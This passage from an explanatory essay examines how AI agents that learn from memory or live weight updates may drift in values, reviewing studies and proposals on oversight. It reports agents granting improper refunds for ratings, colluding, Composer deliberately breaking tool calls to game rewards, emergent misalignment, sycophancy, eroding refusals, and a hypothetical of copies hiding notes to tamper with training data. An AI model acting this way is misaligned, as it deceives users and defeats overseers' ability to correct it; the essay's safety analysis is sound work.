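The researchers also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, using Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60 and then became much worse because, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

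This resembles the case of the bakery with the unreliable van, where ratings also rewarded the wrong thing. Here, one remembered incident was enough to change the agent's behaviour, but the habit it learned was specific to one job. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would also seek approval in a different job, or whether it wanted approval at all. It may have just followed a precedent. Reminding the model that memories were only for reference and that it must decide for itself reduced bad responses in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. This suggests that uncritical copying was part of the problem, though clearly not all of it.

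The same study examined tools and workflows. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a program to unpack an archive, and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. Agents were also bad at spotting malicious code in projects from the internet. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of these projects, but refused 69% when explicitly told to check for safety. These results measure care and skill in computer security, and are weak evidence about values.

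In the workflow experiment, an automated search rearranged the steps of a coding system to improve its scores. The best-scoring version made three attempts at each task and then picked the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the underlying model did not change. This was partly because the selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation. A person inspecting the new workflow would have seen nothing in its steps that looked harmful.

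### Easy problems and profitable collusion

The agents in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had a simpler kind of memory. Before each new decision, they read a complete record of their earlier decisions and rewards.

In the first experiment, an agent solved maths problems either by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool costs 0.5 extra, so it pays for itself on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by

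0.5 / 1.2 ≈ 42 percentage points,

but on a hard problem 0.5 / 5 = 10 points are enough. Skipping the tool on easy problems is therefore sensible, and the question is whether agents would carry the habit over to hard ones.

Both versions of Qwen3-4B used the tool less on hard problems after five easy ones. One version had been trained to use the tool with GRPO, a method that rewards good answers. Its tool use fell from 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. In the version without this training, tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, but accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. GPT-4.1-mini kept using the tool nearly half the time. Using a calculator when a problem is hard is a working habit, though Han and colleagues describe the change as a loss of alignment. The experiment involved no outcome that the agent might care about.

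The second experiment was about spread. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude, and then saw what all the others had done. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%. Those who stayed out kept what they had. If *p* is the chance that enough others join in, colluding pays on average when

1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) > 1,

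which means *p* > 0.5. An agent that has just watched a group succeed has good reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

When collusion required four of the eight agents, training against it reduced the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the reduction didn't last. In one game with the trained models, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion required six or eight agents, early attempts failed, and by the final round collusion had often almost disappeared. The same memory mechanism therefore spread or suppressed collusion, depending on whether the first attempts succeeded.

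The agents mostly updated their expectations of one another, so it would be a stretch to call this a spread of values. In that game, they described their choice as sharing or keeping information, which sounds harmless, and the rewards didn't account for harm to outsiders. The experiment did show that agents can abandon a preference from training within three rounds when they see evidence that the opposite earns higher rewards.

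A third experiment measured how well agents followed their instructions. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some told to push it up and the others to push it down. Agents in a small minority were more likely to break their instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B broke them more often as the bargaining went on. But a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to keep to its role rarely broke them in any round. So the effects of training can last as an agent gains experience, at least when the training targets the exact behaviour that the experience would otherwise change.

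### Which values would spread through notes

A shared memory also selects for values that motivate agents to pass them on, whatever values are common at the start. Alex Mallen makes this argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. Suppose that a few copies of an agent come to want lasting influence, while most only want to finish their tasks. Only the few have a reason to write notes that will give later copies the same aim, so that aim has an advantage even though it starts out rare.

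Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this. Occasionally it leaves a note, in a form people can't read, to make later copies care more about AI welfare. The later copies write more such notes. Eventually they care enough to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

Whether a value like this spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to before someone deletes it. If 50 sessions read a note, and one in 40 of them writes another like it, the average is

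50 / 40 = 1.25,

and after ten rounds of copying, one note has become about nine. If the operator clears the store after 30 sessions instead, the average is 0.75 and the notes die out. The numbers are made up, but they show that deletion doesn't have to be perfect to work, and that a rare tendency could become common without any single session looking alarming. Dreaming could push in either direction. It removes duplicates, but it also looks for patterns that many agents share, and nine similar notes might look like a consensus.

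Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 and acknowledged that nobody had seen a clear example. In the nearest documented cases, people spread chatbot personas from one conversation to another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in long conversations. In her account, chatbots with these personas persuaded users to bring them back in new chats, share "seed prompts" that would produce the same character for others, and post descriptions of it online. Herd mentions a similar character, often called Nova, that says it is self-aware and wants to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature helped it persist, though Herd hadn't checked these reports closely.

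These cases fit Mallen's argument, since the characters that spread were ones that wanted to continue. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because a character with no interest in being copied would have left few traces. The characters spread as seed prompts, which probably worked by calling up a role the model could already play, as in the experiments on persona drift within a session.

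Agents that share files no longer need a person to pass text between them. Several copies of the coding agent Claude Code can already read the same instruction file while working on one project. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes a possible next step, in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and uses them to start new agents. Written memory may be riskier than learning in the weights in this respect, because a text file is far easier to copy.

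### A trained editor and a readable file

Memory agents have two features with no counterpart in human evolution. First, an agent's notes pass through a model that has already learned a great deal about human values. If the assistant notices that optimistic delivery times bring better ratings, it can recognise that quoting them would be dishonest, and it might save nothing or save a warning. The baker's brain strengthened her love of baking without any check on whether it served her genes. Second, if the assistant saves the wrong lesson, someone can read the file and delete the line.

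The experiments so far hardly test the first of these. Han and colleagues' agents received every past decision and reward automatically, and Shao and colleagues wrote the 40 histories themselves. Only their coding agent chose which strategies to write down, and the lessons it saved weakened its refusals. None of these studies had a careful model maintain its memories for months with instructions to keep its values in mind, so a well-designed system may fail less than these did. The experiments do show that models often follow a bad precedent when shown one, even when they would behave well without it.

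Checking notes for accuracy won't be enough either. Dreaming corrected the note that put the building on the wrong side of the mountain because the session log contradicted it. But a note that refunds bring high ratings is true, so it would match the log. A reviewer has to predict how the agent is likely to act on a true note, which is much harder. Mallen adds that an agent may be able to hide a message in ordinary text, and that a model that agrees with a harmful note may not report it. He suggests monitoring the agent with a copy that has no access to the memory, although that copy would also miss context it might need.

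Written memories are relatively easy to edit. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore earlier versions. A company can also make a shared store read-only for most agents, so that one copy can't pass on what it learns to all the others. An easy way to test whether an agent is learning anything, which Lorica recommends, is to compare it with an identical one whose memory the operator wipes between tasks. The same comparison would show whether the agent's notes have made it less honest. Humans can't be tested this way, because no person has an identical copy who hasn't lived the same life.

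It is unclear how much people will use these powers, partly because there can be so much to read. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, Fable 5's notes from its *Pokémon* game would take about half an hour to read, and Sonnet 3.7's about 11 hours. It is encouraging that the better model left less to check. But knowledge that a model organises from other documents can be much harder to check. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that Claude built a wiki from company documents containing about 420 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, one person would need about ten working years just to read the sources, so in practice other models would have to do most of the checking.

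The developer may also have no access to the notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the business that runs the agent stores them wherever it chooses on its own computers, and it can arrange for Anthropic to keep none of the data. There are good reasons for this, such as customers' privacy. But then only the bakery can inspect the assistant's memory, and the owner may be happy with the ratings and see no reason to step in. The developer can then influence the assistant only through what it built into the model beforehand.

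Deleting a note doesn't undo its effects. The assistant may already have written a pricing tool based on it, or mentioned it in emails and shared documents. Mallen points out that such documents can serve as long-term memory, so an agent could relearn the same lesson from its own earlier work.

### The five questions for memory agents

| Question | Answer for agents with written memories |
|---|---|
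| Starting point | The model begins with whatever values training gave it, and returns to them if someone removes the notes. |
| Learning signal | It varies. Ratings and task scores often differ from the developer's aim, but the model can partly judge for itself what to keep. |
| Ratio of inner to outer learning | Far lower than in humans for one agent, and higher when many share a store. |
| Correction | Easy in principle, if someone with access to the notes looks and wants to change them. |
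| Accumulation | Yes, across sessions and copies, but later lessons often displace earlier ones. |

The ratio of sessions to outer steps depends on how many agents share a memory store. Suppose one assistant works through 20 sessions a day, and its developer releases a new model every 90 days. That makes 1,800 sessions per outer step, compared with Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates per human generation. If a thousand bakeries shared one memory store, the number would rise to 1.8 million. But most of those sessions would add nothing lasting to the store, and the notes that remained would hold a tiny fraction of the information in the model's weights.

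When a developer replaces an agent's model, the operator can connect the new model to the old one's memory files. The new model then starts with lessons it didn't learn itself, from a model that the developer may have replaced because of its faults. Human culture similarly passes values from one generation to the next, but the new model doesn't have to accept what the old one wrote. If it has better values or judgement, it can reread the notes and discard the bad ones.

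## Models whose weights change while in use

If the bakery assistant writes down a bad lesson, the owner can find the line and delete it, but a lesson learned through a change to the assistant's weights isn't stored as a line of text. It can also affect everything the assistant does without the assistant having to look it up. These two properties make a weight change the closest AI equivalent of what years of baking did to the baker's brain.

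### Who updates a released model

Few products learn this way. A 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, noted that developers still freeze a model's weights before they release it. The columnist guessed that safety concerns were the reason. Cost is probably another. Serving many users at once from one set of weights saves money, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a provider would lose this saving if each user had different weights. According to the essay, developers will probably start with updates that they calculate separately and share among many users.

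Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. An earlier model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step.

Cursor chooses the reward, runs the training and decides whether to release the result. Users contribute only their reactions. Cursor says Composer 2.5 started out as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so Moonshot has no part in what Composer learns from programmers.

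### How a programmer's complaint changes Composer

A reaction becomes a changed weight in four steps:

1. A programmer asks Composer for a change to some code, and then responds to the result, perhaps with a complaint.
2. Cursor's software records the response. Its servers combine billions of tokens of such interactions and turn them into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in the light of those rewards.
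4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The measured gains are modest. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the retrained model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Tab learned to make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

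Composer also learned two tricks. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a correctly formatted tool call, and Cursor originally threw away any example with a broken one. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds with probability *p*. An honest attempt then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is below zero when *p* < 0.5. A broken call earned nothing, so it was the better choice on hard tasks, and Composer began to break its calls deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

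Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more loopholes to exploit, but argue that it is harder to get away with, because a programmer with a job to finish notices when it isn't getting done, while a simulated test just records a higher score. They treat each trick as a bug report. This works for tricks that annoy people, but if customers rate the bakery assistant before their cakes arrive, the same kind of monitoring would count its optimistic delivery times as an improvement.

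### Homework that must not look like AI

Composer learns from the pooled reactions of many programmers. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that can learn from one person. OpenClaw is an agent that works on its user's own computer. After each reply, a second model, the judge, reads what the user says next. The judge votes several times on whether the reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward.

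Often the user also says what was wrong. The judge then condenses the correction into a hint, and the system works out how likely each word of the reply would have been if the agent had seen the hint first. Suppose the agent starts an answer with a bold heading with probability 0.6, but only 0.06 when a hint tells it to avoid them. The difference in log-probability is

ln(0.06 / 0.6) ≈ −2.3.

The method caps such differences at 1 in either direction, so this one counts as −1, and training makes bold headings less likely. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples. The cap applies to each correction separately, so it doesn't limit how far the model can move over thousands of corrections.

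In one experiment, a simulated student used the agent to do maths homework and wanted to hide the fact. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. A simulated teaching assistant, who wanted detailed grading, and a simulated teacher, who wanted friendly comments, used the agent too. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply suited each user three times in a row:

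| Method | Each user trains a separate agent | All three share one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Mem0, which saves notes | 15.1 | 14.5 |

For a single user, changing the weights was hardly faster than taking notes. The advantage came from sharing a model among users. Sharing also meant that a student's wish to conceal AI use helped train the model that graded the homework.

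*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites this as arguably a case of an agent learning in a job with bad incentives. The job does have bad incentives, but the reward strengthened plain formatting, which is harmless. The agent, a small model with 4 billion weights, may have learned only to write plainly, or it may also have become more willing to help people pass off AI work as their own. The experiment measured only whether its replies suited the users. To find out which happened, someone could ask the trained agent to help with a job application that requires applicants to disclose any use of AI.

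### A model that writes its own lessons

In the research system SEAL, the training data comes from the model itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare this to a student who revises from her own notes instead of the textbook. SEAL doesn't use anyone's reactions. The path to a changed weight starts with a document:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications.
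2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list.
3. It asks the copy questions about the passage, which the copy can no longer see.
4. If the copy did well, the system trains the original model to write more lists like that one, and discards the copy.

Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on the passage alone raised its share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding lists the model had written itself raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of training in writing the lists, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

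SEAL has the same two loops as the experiments with evolved rewards. The outer loop improves how the model studies, and what a copy learns about a passage is lost with the copy, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. But SEAL's outer loop rewards correct answers, which are what the researchers want. Zweiger and colleagues also let one model keep every update as it worked through a series of passages, and its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined.

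The model learned facts in one experiment and how to prepare for visual puzzles in another, so SEAL provides little evidence about values. But it does give a model some influence over its future weights. Pope thought AIs that refine their own training data were riskier than other systems. If a model that tends to flatter wrote its own customer service lessons, some flattery would probably get into them, and step 3 would catch it only if the questions covered flattery. People still decide how much freedom the model has. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle use any program to update itself, but SEAL and the follow-up study let it choose only training data and a few settings.

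### Training in workplaces nobody chose

Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on. If a training task rewards cheating, the developer can fix or remove it, and can add examples of good conduct to balance the rest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers would lose this control over agents that learn mostly on the job. Such an agent in effect goes through another stage of training, in which the objective is to do well at whatever job it has, and nobody chose that job for its effect on the agent's character.

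The essay's evidence is mostly about people. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. People whose success depends on engagement figures may drift toward whatever grabs attention. The essay also suggests that jobs lasting weeks could encourage an agent to plan further ahead and care more about results.

The human examples are plausible, but people also choose jobs that suit them, so some of those salespeople may have been manipulative already. The argument also depends on the word "most", but Cursor still trains Composer largely in simulated coding environments and writes the reward for the live training too. The bigger uncertainty is whether learned habits generalise. If an assistant learns to be slightly dishonest about delivery times, its owner has a manageable problem if the habit stops there and a much worse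 one if it spreads to other subjects.

### What narrow training does to the rest of a model

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

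Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code apparently didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. Other teams have produced this emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Another team produced it with examples of reward hacking, which is closer to what a deployed agent might learn on its own.

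Whether this counts as a new value is debatable. The change lasts because it is in the weights, and it affects behaviour across many subjects. But Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas the baker's love of baking leads her to prefer some ways of spending a Saturday over others. The change looks more like a model taking on the character of someone who would write such code.

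The effect is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. With lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. They found only limited evidence of a stable change inside the models.

Few workplaces reward pure sabotage, so these rates aren't a forecast for ordinary jobs. Bad examples would normally be a small part of what an agent learns from. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what happens when harmless data dilutes them. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and asked the usual questions in two ways:

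| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, asked normally | GPT-4o, asked to answer in a code template | GPT-4.1, asked to answer in a code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The harmless data had hidden the problem without removing it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also corrected an earlier result by showing that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on insecure code that users requested for teaching, but gives misaligned answers only when a question contains cues like those in the training data.

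This is a problem for agents that learn on the job, because the cues that trigger a learned behavior are part of the job. An assistant that had picked up bad habits from bakery orders might answer general questions about honesty well and mislead people only when handling such orders.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

One of the best tests of correction so far took place in April 2025. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 the company had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

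OpenAI explained in a post on May 2 that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had collected the ratings beforehand and trained GPT-4o on them in one batch, so the model wasn't learning continuously. But the ratings had the same fault as those from the bakery's customers, and training on them produced a tendency that showed up across many kinds of conversation. OpenAI had largely undone it within five days of the first release.

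OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the sycophantic version. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the other results were good. It caught the problem after release because the change was sudden and hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

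A slow change would be harder to reverse. A model that gets new weights every five hours goes through 432 versions in 90 days. If its behaviour got steadily worse and the developer had a good test for it, they could find the version where the decline began in about nine tests by halving the range each time. But restoring the version before it would throw away everything useful the model had learned since.

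### More training, or a second level?

Pope objected to the evolution analogy because gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce behaviour. It does this whether an update comes before release or months after. By his reasoning, Composer's live learning is simply more training, and Byrnes would say much the same about any algorithm that keeps running in use. They seem to be right about Composer, because the outer process has not stopped. Cursor still chooses the reward, sees the results and fixes problems.

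The answer depends on whose aims we mean. Anyone with a suitable server can download an open model and train it with OpenClaw-RL on one user's reactions. The user and whoever runs the server can still correct the model, but the company that released it can't, and may never know it was retrained. In that respect the company is in evolution's position, although it gave the model far more to start with than a genome gives a baby. The algorithm is the same as in Composer's case, so there is a second level here only because the developer can no longer correct the model.

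The designs of some experimental networks come closer to a second level. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a design from Google researchers in which part of the network changes its own weights as it reads. Ordinary training teaches this part how to learn, including what to store and what to forget. Afterwards it updates itself whenever the text is unexpected, without an engineer preparing any data. The signal for these updates is a kind of prediction error and doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it seems better suited to forming memories than values. The largest version in the experiments had only 760 million weights.

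### Keeping old values through new updates

Developers could screen what a model learns from, but this is harder with live learning than with a fixed dataset, because a malicious user can supply harmful examples one at a time, each of which looks innocent. Some harmful data may look innocent even in bulk. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, then deleted every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

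Another idea is to repeat character training, the part of post-training that gives a model its values and manner. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical company that does a little of this training every day before it releases the new weights, in a cycle like Cursor's. Jackson and colleagues describe no such step in Cursor's own cycle. In a test of dilution, Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then passed the standard questions, but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled code. Daily character training would therefore have to cover the situations in which the agent works. Live learning could help, since a developer who sees an agent behave badly in a new situation can quickly train it to do better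 there.

Researchers have also developed methods to stop new training from overwriting what a model learned earlier. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats continual alignment as a separate stage of training and describes three families of methods. A developer can mix in stored examples from earlier training, limit how much the weights that mattered most for that training can change, or freeze the old weights and add new ones.

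Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, combine some of these ideas. Their method stores some old examples and multiplies the usual training loss for each example by

(1 − σ(*r*))²,

where σ(*r*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ), and *r* measures how much more strongly the model has come to prefer the good answer to the bad one. An example with *r* = 0 gets a weight of 0.25. When the model has learned the preference well and *r* = 3, the weight is only 0.002, so training mostly leaves that example alone. The method then compares each update to the weights with earlier ones and halves the part that points along the same directions, where it might interfere with what the model learned before.

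In a test of the training method LifeAlign, a model learned six sets of preferences in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. As it learned later sets, its performance on earlier ones fell by an average of 13.4 points with ordinary training and rose by an average of 0.9 with LifeAlign. An AI judge gave the final LifeAlign model 57.4 out of 100, compared with 39.7 after ordinary training and 57.0 for a model that had learned all six sets together.

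So forgetting looks like a problem engineers can solve, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But all six sets contained preferences that the researchers wanted the model to have. If customers' ratings reward misleading estimates, a method like this would help the assistant learn to mislead without forgetting its earlier lessons. The method doesn't determine whether the new lesson or the earlier ones should take priority.

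### Tests that go out of date

A safety test applies only to the weights a model had when it was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from what satisfies its users. Some users object to its refusals, most of them security professionals or annoyed developers with legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to comply, though no one attacked it or decided that it should.

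Each step could be too small to notice. Suppose the assistant at first refuses 99% of a certain kind of request, so the odds of refusal are 99 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 4.6. If each day's learning lowers that logarithm by 0.05, the refusal rate after one day is 98.95%. After 90 days the logarithm is about 0.1, and the refusal rate is 52%. A developer who compared each version with the previous day's would never see a fall of much more than one percentage point. Comparing each version with the one that passed the original tests would reveal the problem within weeks.

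The Oxford group proposes a limit of this kind on how far a model may move from its tested state, with automatic retesting if it goes further. It also suggests logging what a model has learned and separating the parts of a network that hold its safety training from the parts that keep learning. None of these proposals is fully developed. Frequent testing also has a drawback, because a model that learns from everything may learn from the tests and behave well only when it recognises one. The group hopes developers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived each update, but existing tools for examining networks mostly assume that the weights do not change.

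Cursor tests every version before release, which shows that frequent testing is practical for a single shared model. Testing would be much harder if a thousand bakeries each had a model with its own weights. Tests also catch only the problems they are designed to detect, as OpenAI discovered.

### The five questions for models that update their weights

Like memory agents, these models start with the values and knowledge their training gave them, but learning during use can change the weights that store them. The owner of a memory agent can delete its notes to get the original model back, but once the weights have changed, the owner can restore the old values only from a saved copy of the old weights.

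The systems differ most in their learning signal. SEAL rewards correct answers, which is what its designers want. Composer's reward is Cursor's best estimate of what programmers want, and Cursor has had to fix it at least twice. OpenClaw-RL rewards whatever its judge rates as pleasing to the user. This makes it the most similar to human reward circuitry, which also responds strongly to other people's approval.

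To estimate the ratio of inner to outer learning, we can count each of Composer's live updates as an inner step and each major release as an outer step. With an update every five hours and a major release every 90 days, the ratio is 432 to 1, about three million times smaller than Pope's figure for humans. The gap looks smaller when measured by the amount of text. If each update used 5 billion tokens, 90 days of updates would use 2.2 trillion, or about 1/17 of the text in Qwen3's original training. Most of Composer's learning still happens before release, but the share from live updates is no longer negligible.

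Anyone with the old weights, a test that detects the problem and a reason to run it can correct the model. The Mint columnist's proposal would give the business that uses the model a reason to run the test. If a developer's safeguards can survive continual learning, the developer would not be liable for what a customer's model learned later, and the customer would be strictly liable. The columnist'suggested division resembles the one for electricity, where the company isn't responsible for the wiring beyond the meter. The bakery's owner would then have a good reason to check on the assistant, but probably not the skill to examine its weights.

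Learning stored in a model's weights accumulates until later learning overwrites it, and when users share the same weights, it reaches all of them at the next release. It may not carry over to the next model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the Kimi K2.5 network, so Composer 2.5 would lack anything Composer 2 had learned from its users unless Cursor trained it in again.

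## Future agents that learn for years with little supervision

Cursor decides when to release each new version of Composer, and people can read and delete what memory agents write. An agent would resemble the human case more if it learned for years without anyone checking what it learned. Suppose the bakery's owner puts the assistant in charge of the whole business, lets it hire staff and rewrite its own software, and then leaves for five years without checking on it. Cases like this are still hypothetical, so people have argued about them mostly without experiments.

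### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes still thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AGI, because programmers will design AGI deliberately. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who wants to make humans that are good at passing on their genes. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of innate drives, each for a sensible reason. For example, pain discourages injury, and sugar is rewarding when they are hungry. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa 100,000 years ago, adjusts it until it works, then leaves and returns in 2025.

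Much of Ev's design still works. People avoid injury and eat when they are hungry. But some also care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of their tattoos. Ev gave people a drive to explore so that they would learn the land around them, and some now satisfy it with video games. Others have altered her design by taking drugs to suppress their appetite and hormones to prevent pregnancy.

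Ev never made people want to pass on their genes as such. This hardly mattered in her test environment, where the drives she gave them led to roughly the right behaviour, but it mattered more as people gained the power to reshape their surroundings. Byrnes thinks cultures tend to drift toward things that satisfy the drives more directly, such as ice cream and social media, even though individuals often resist, as he does in not wanting to take cocaine.

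Byrnes summarises a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two writers on AI, who point out that humans haven't died out, that most still want children, and that their descendants may settle other planets. He answers that we can't say whether Ev should be disappointed, because many different goals would have led her to the same design. If people one day replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she had wanted DNA in particular. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that AGI programmers may be surprised in the same way.

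A commenter thought the story showed more continuity than Byrnes allowed. The commenter argued that people still avoid pain even though many of the dangers are new, so an AI with a strongly reinforced aversion to killing humans might keep it through equally large changes. That may be right, but people are born with a pain detector that responds to a car crash much as it does to a fall from a tree. An aversion to killing people depends on the concept of a person, which an agent could revise. In Herd's example, an agent decides that some AIs are people.

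Byrnes's version of the analogy drops natural selection and the assumption that the outer process has no foresight. It keeps the two levels, in which Ev chooses the drives and the learning algorithm, and values form later, when she can't correct them. Pope's objection that gradient descent is unlike natural selection therefore doesn't affect this version, but the analogy depends heavily on Ev being absent while values form. It also starts with babies, whereas today's models already contain a great deal of knowledge about what people want when they are deployed.

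### Generating, selecting and building on ideas

In the story, Ev also designed wasps and trees, and returned to each after 5,000 generations. When they surprised her, the cause was usually something outside them, such as a colder climate. Humans surprised her far more because they had changed their own situation. Byrnes attributes this to three ingredients of open-ended learning:

1. Generation: people come up with ideas and pass them on.
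2. Selection: they tell the good ideas from the bad ones.
3. Accumulation: they keep the good ones and build on them, with no obvious limit.

A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them new data.

Selection can work by trial and error or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Evolution uses only trial and error, while mathematicians relied on discernment for centuries before software could check proofs. AI systems have had a perfect external check on their work in a few areas, such as chess and formal proofs, but no such check exists for law, moral philosophy or running a business.

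Byrnes thinks Pope's account of human progress focuses on how much people pass on to each other and neglects selection and accumulation. Pope suggested that AIs might improve suddenly if they gathered new data very fast, for example through biology experiments. Byrnes objects to treating data as the only bottleneck. Some scientists have made far more progress per measurement than others because they better understood what to measure and what the results meant.

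When he wrote this, he thought public AI models lacked the second and third ingredients in any lasting form. A model could notice in a chat that an idea was wrong, but this didn't change what it knew the next day. Agents that rewrite their own notes between sessions can now retain such corrections to a limited extent, though their gains are still small in some tests. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where humans are furthest ahead of AI.

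An agent with all three ingredients would keep giving itself new options. After three years in charge, the bakery assistant might be able to buy a rival, lobby the town council or sell its scheduling software to other shops. Its developer would never have tested how it handled such options, just as Ev never tested people's eating habits in a world with ice cream.

Byrnes explains why abilities might survive years of learning with little supervision better than values do. Generating, selecting and building on ideas works in any orderly world, and experience corrects false beliefs. If the assistant thinks a van can make 20 deliveries an hour, late cakes will soon show that it can't. Nothing comparable corrects a bad value. If the assistant comes to care more about the bakery's growth than about honesty, the bakery may still grow, which would give the assistant no reason to change.

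### When an agent simplifies its values

New options can change what an agent does without changing what it values. But an agent may also revise its values by thinking about them, with no reward involved. *Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes one way this could happen, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

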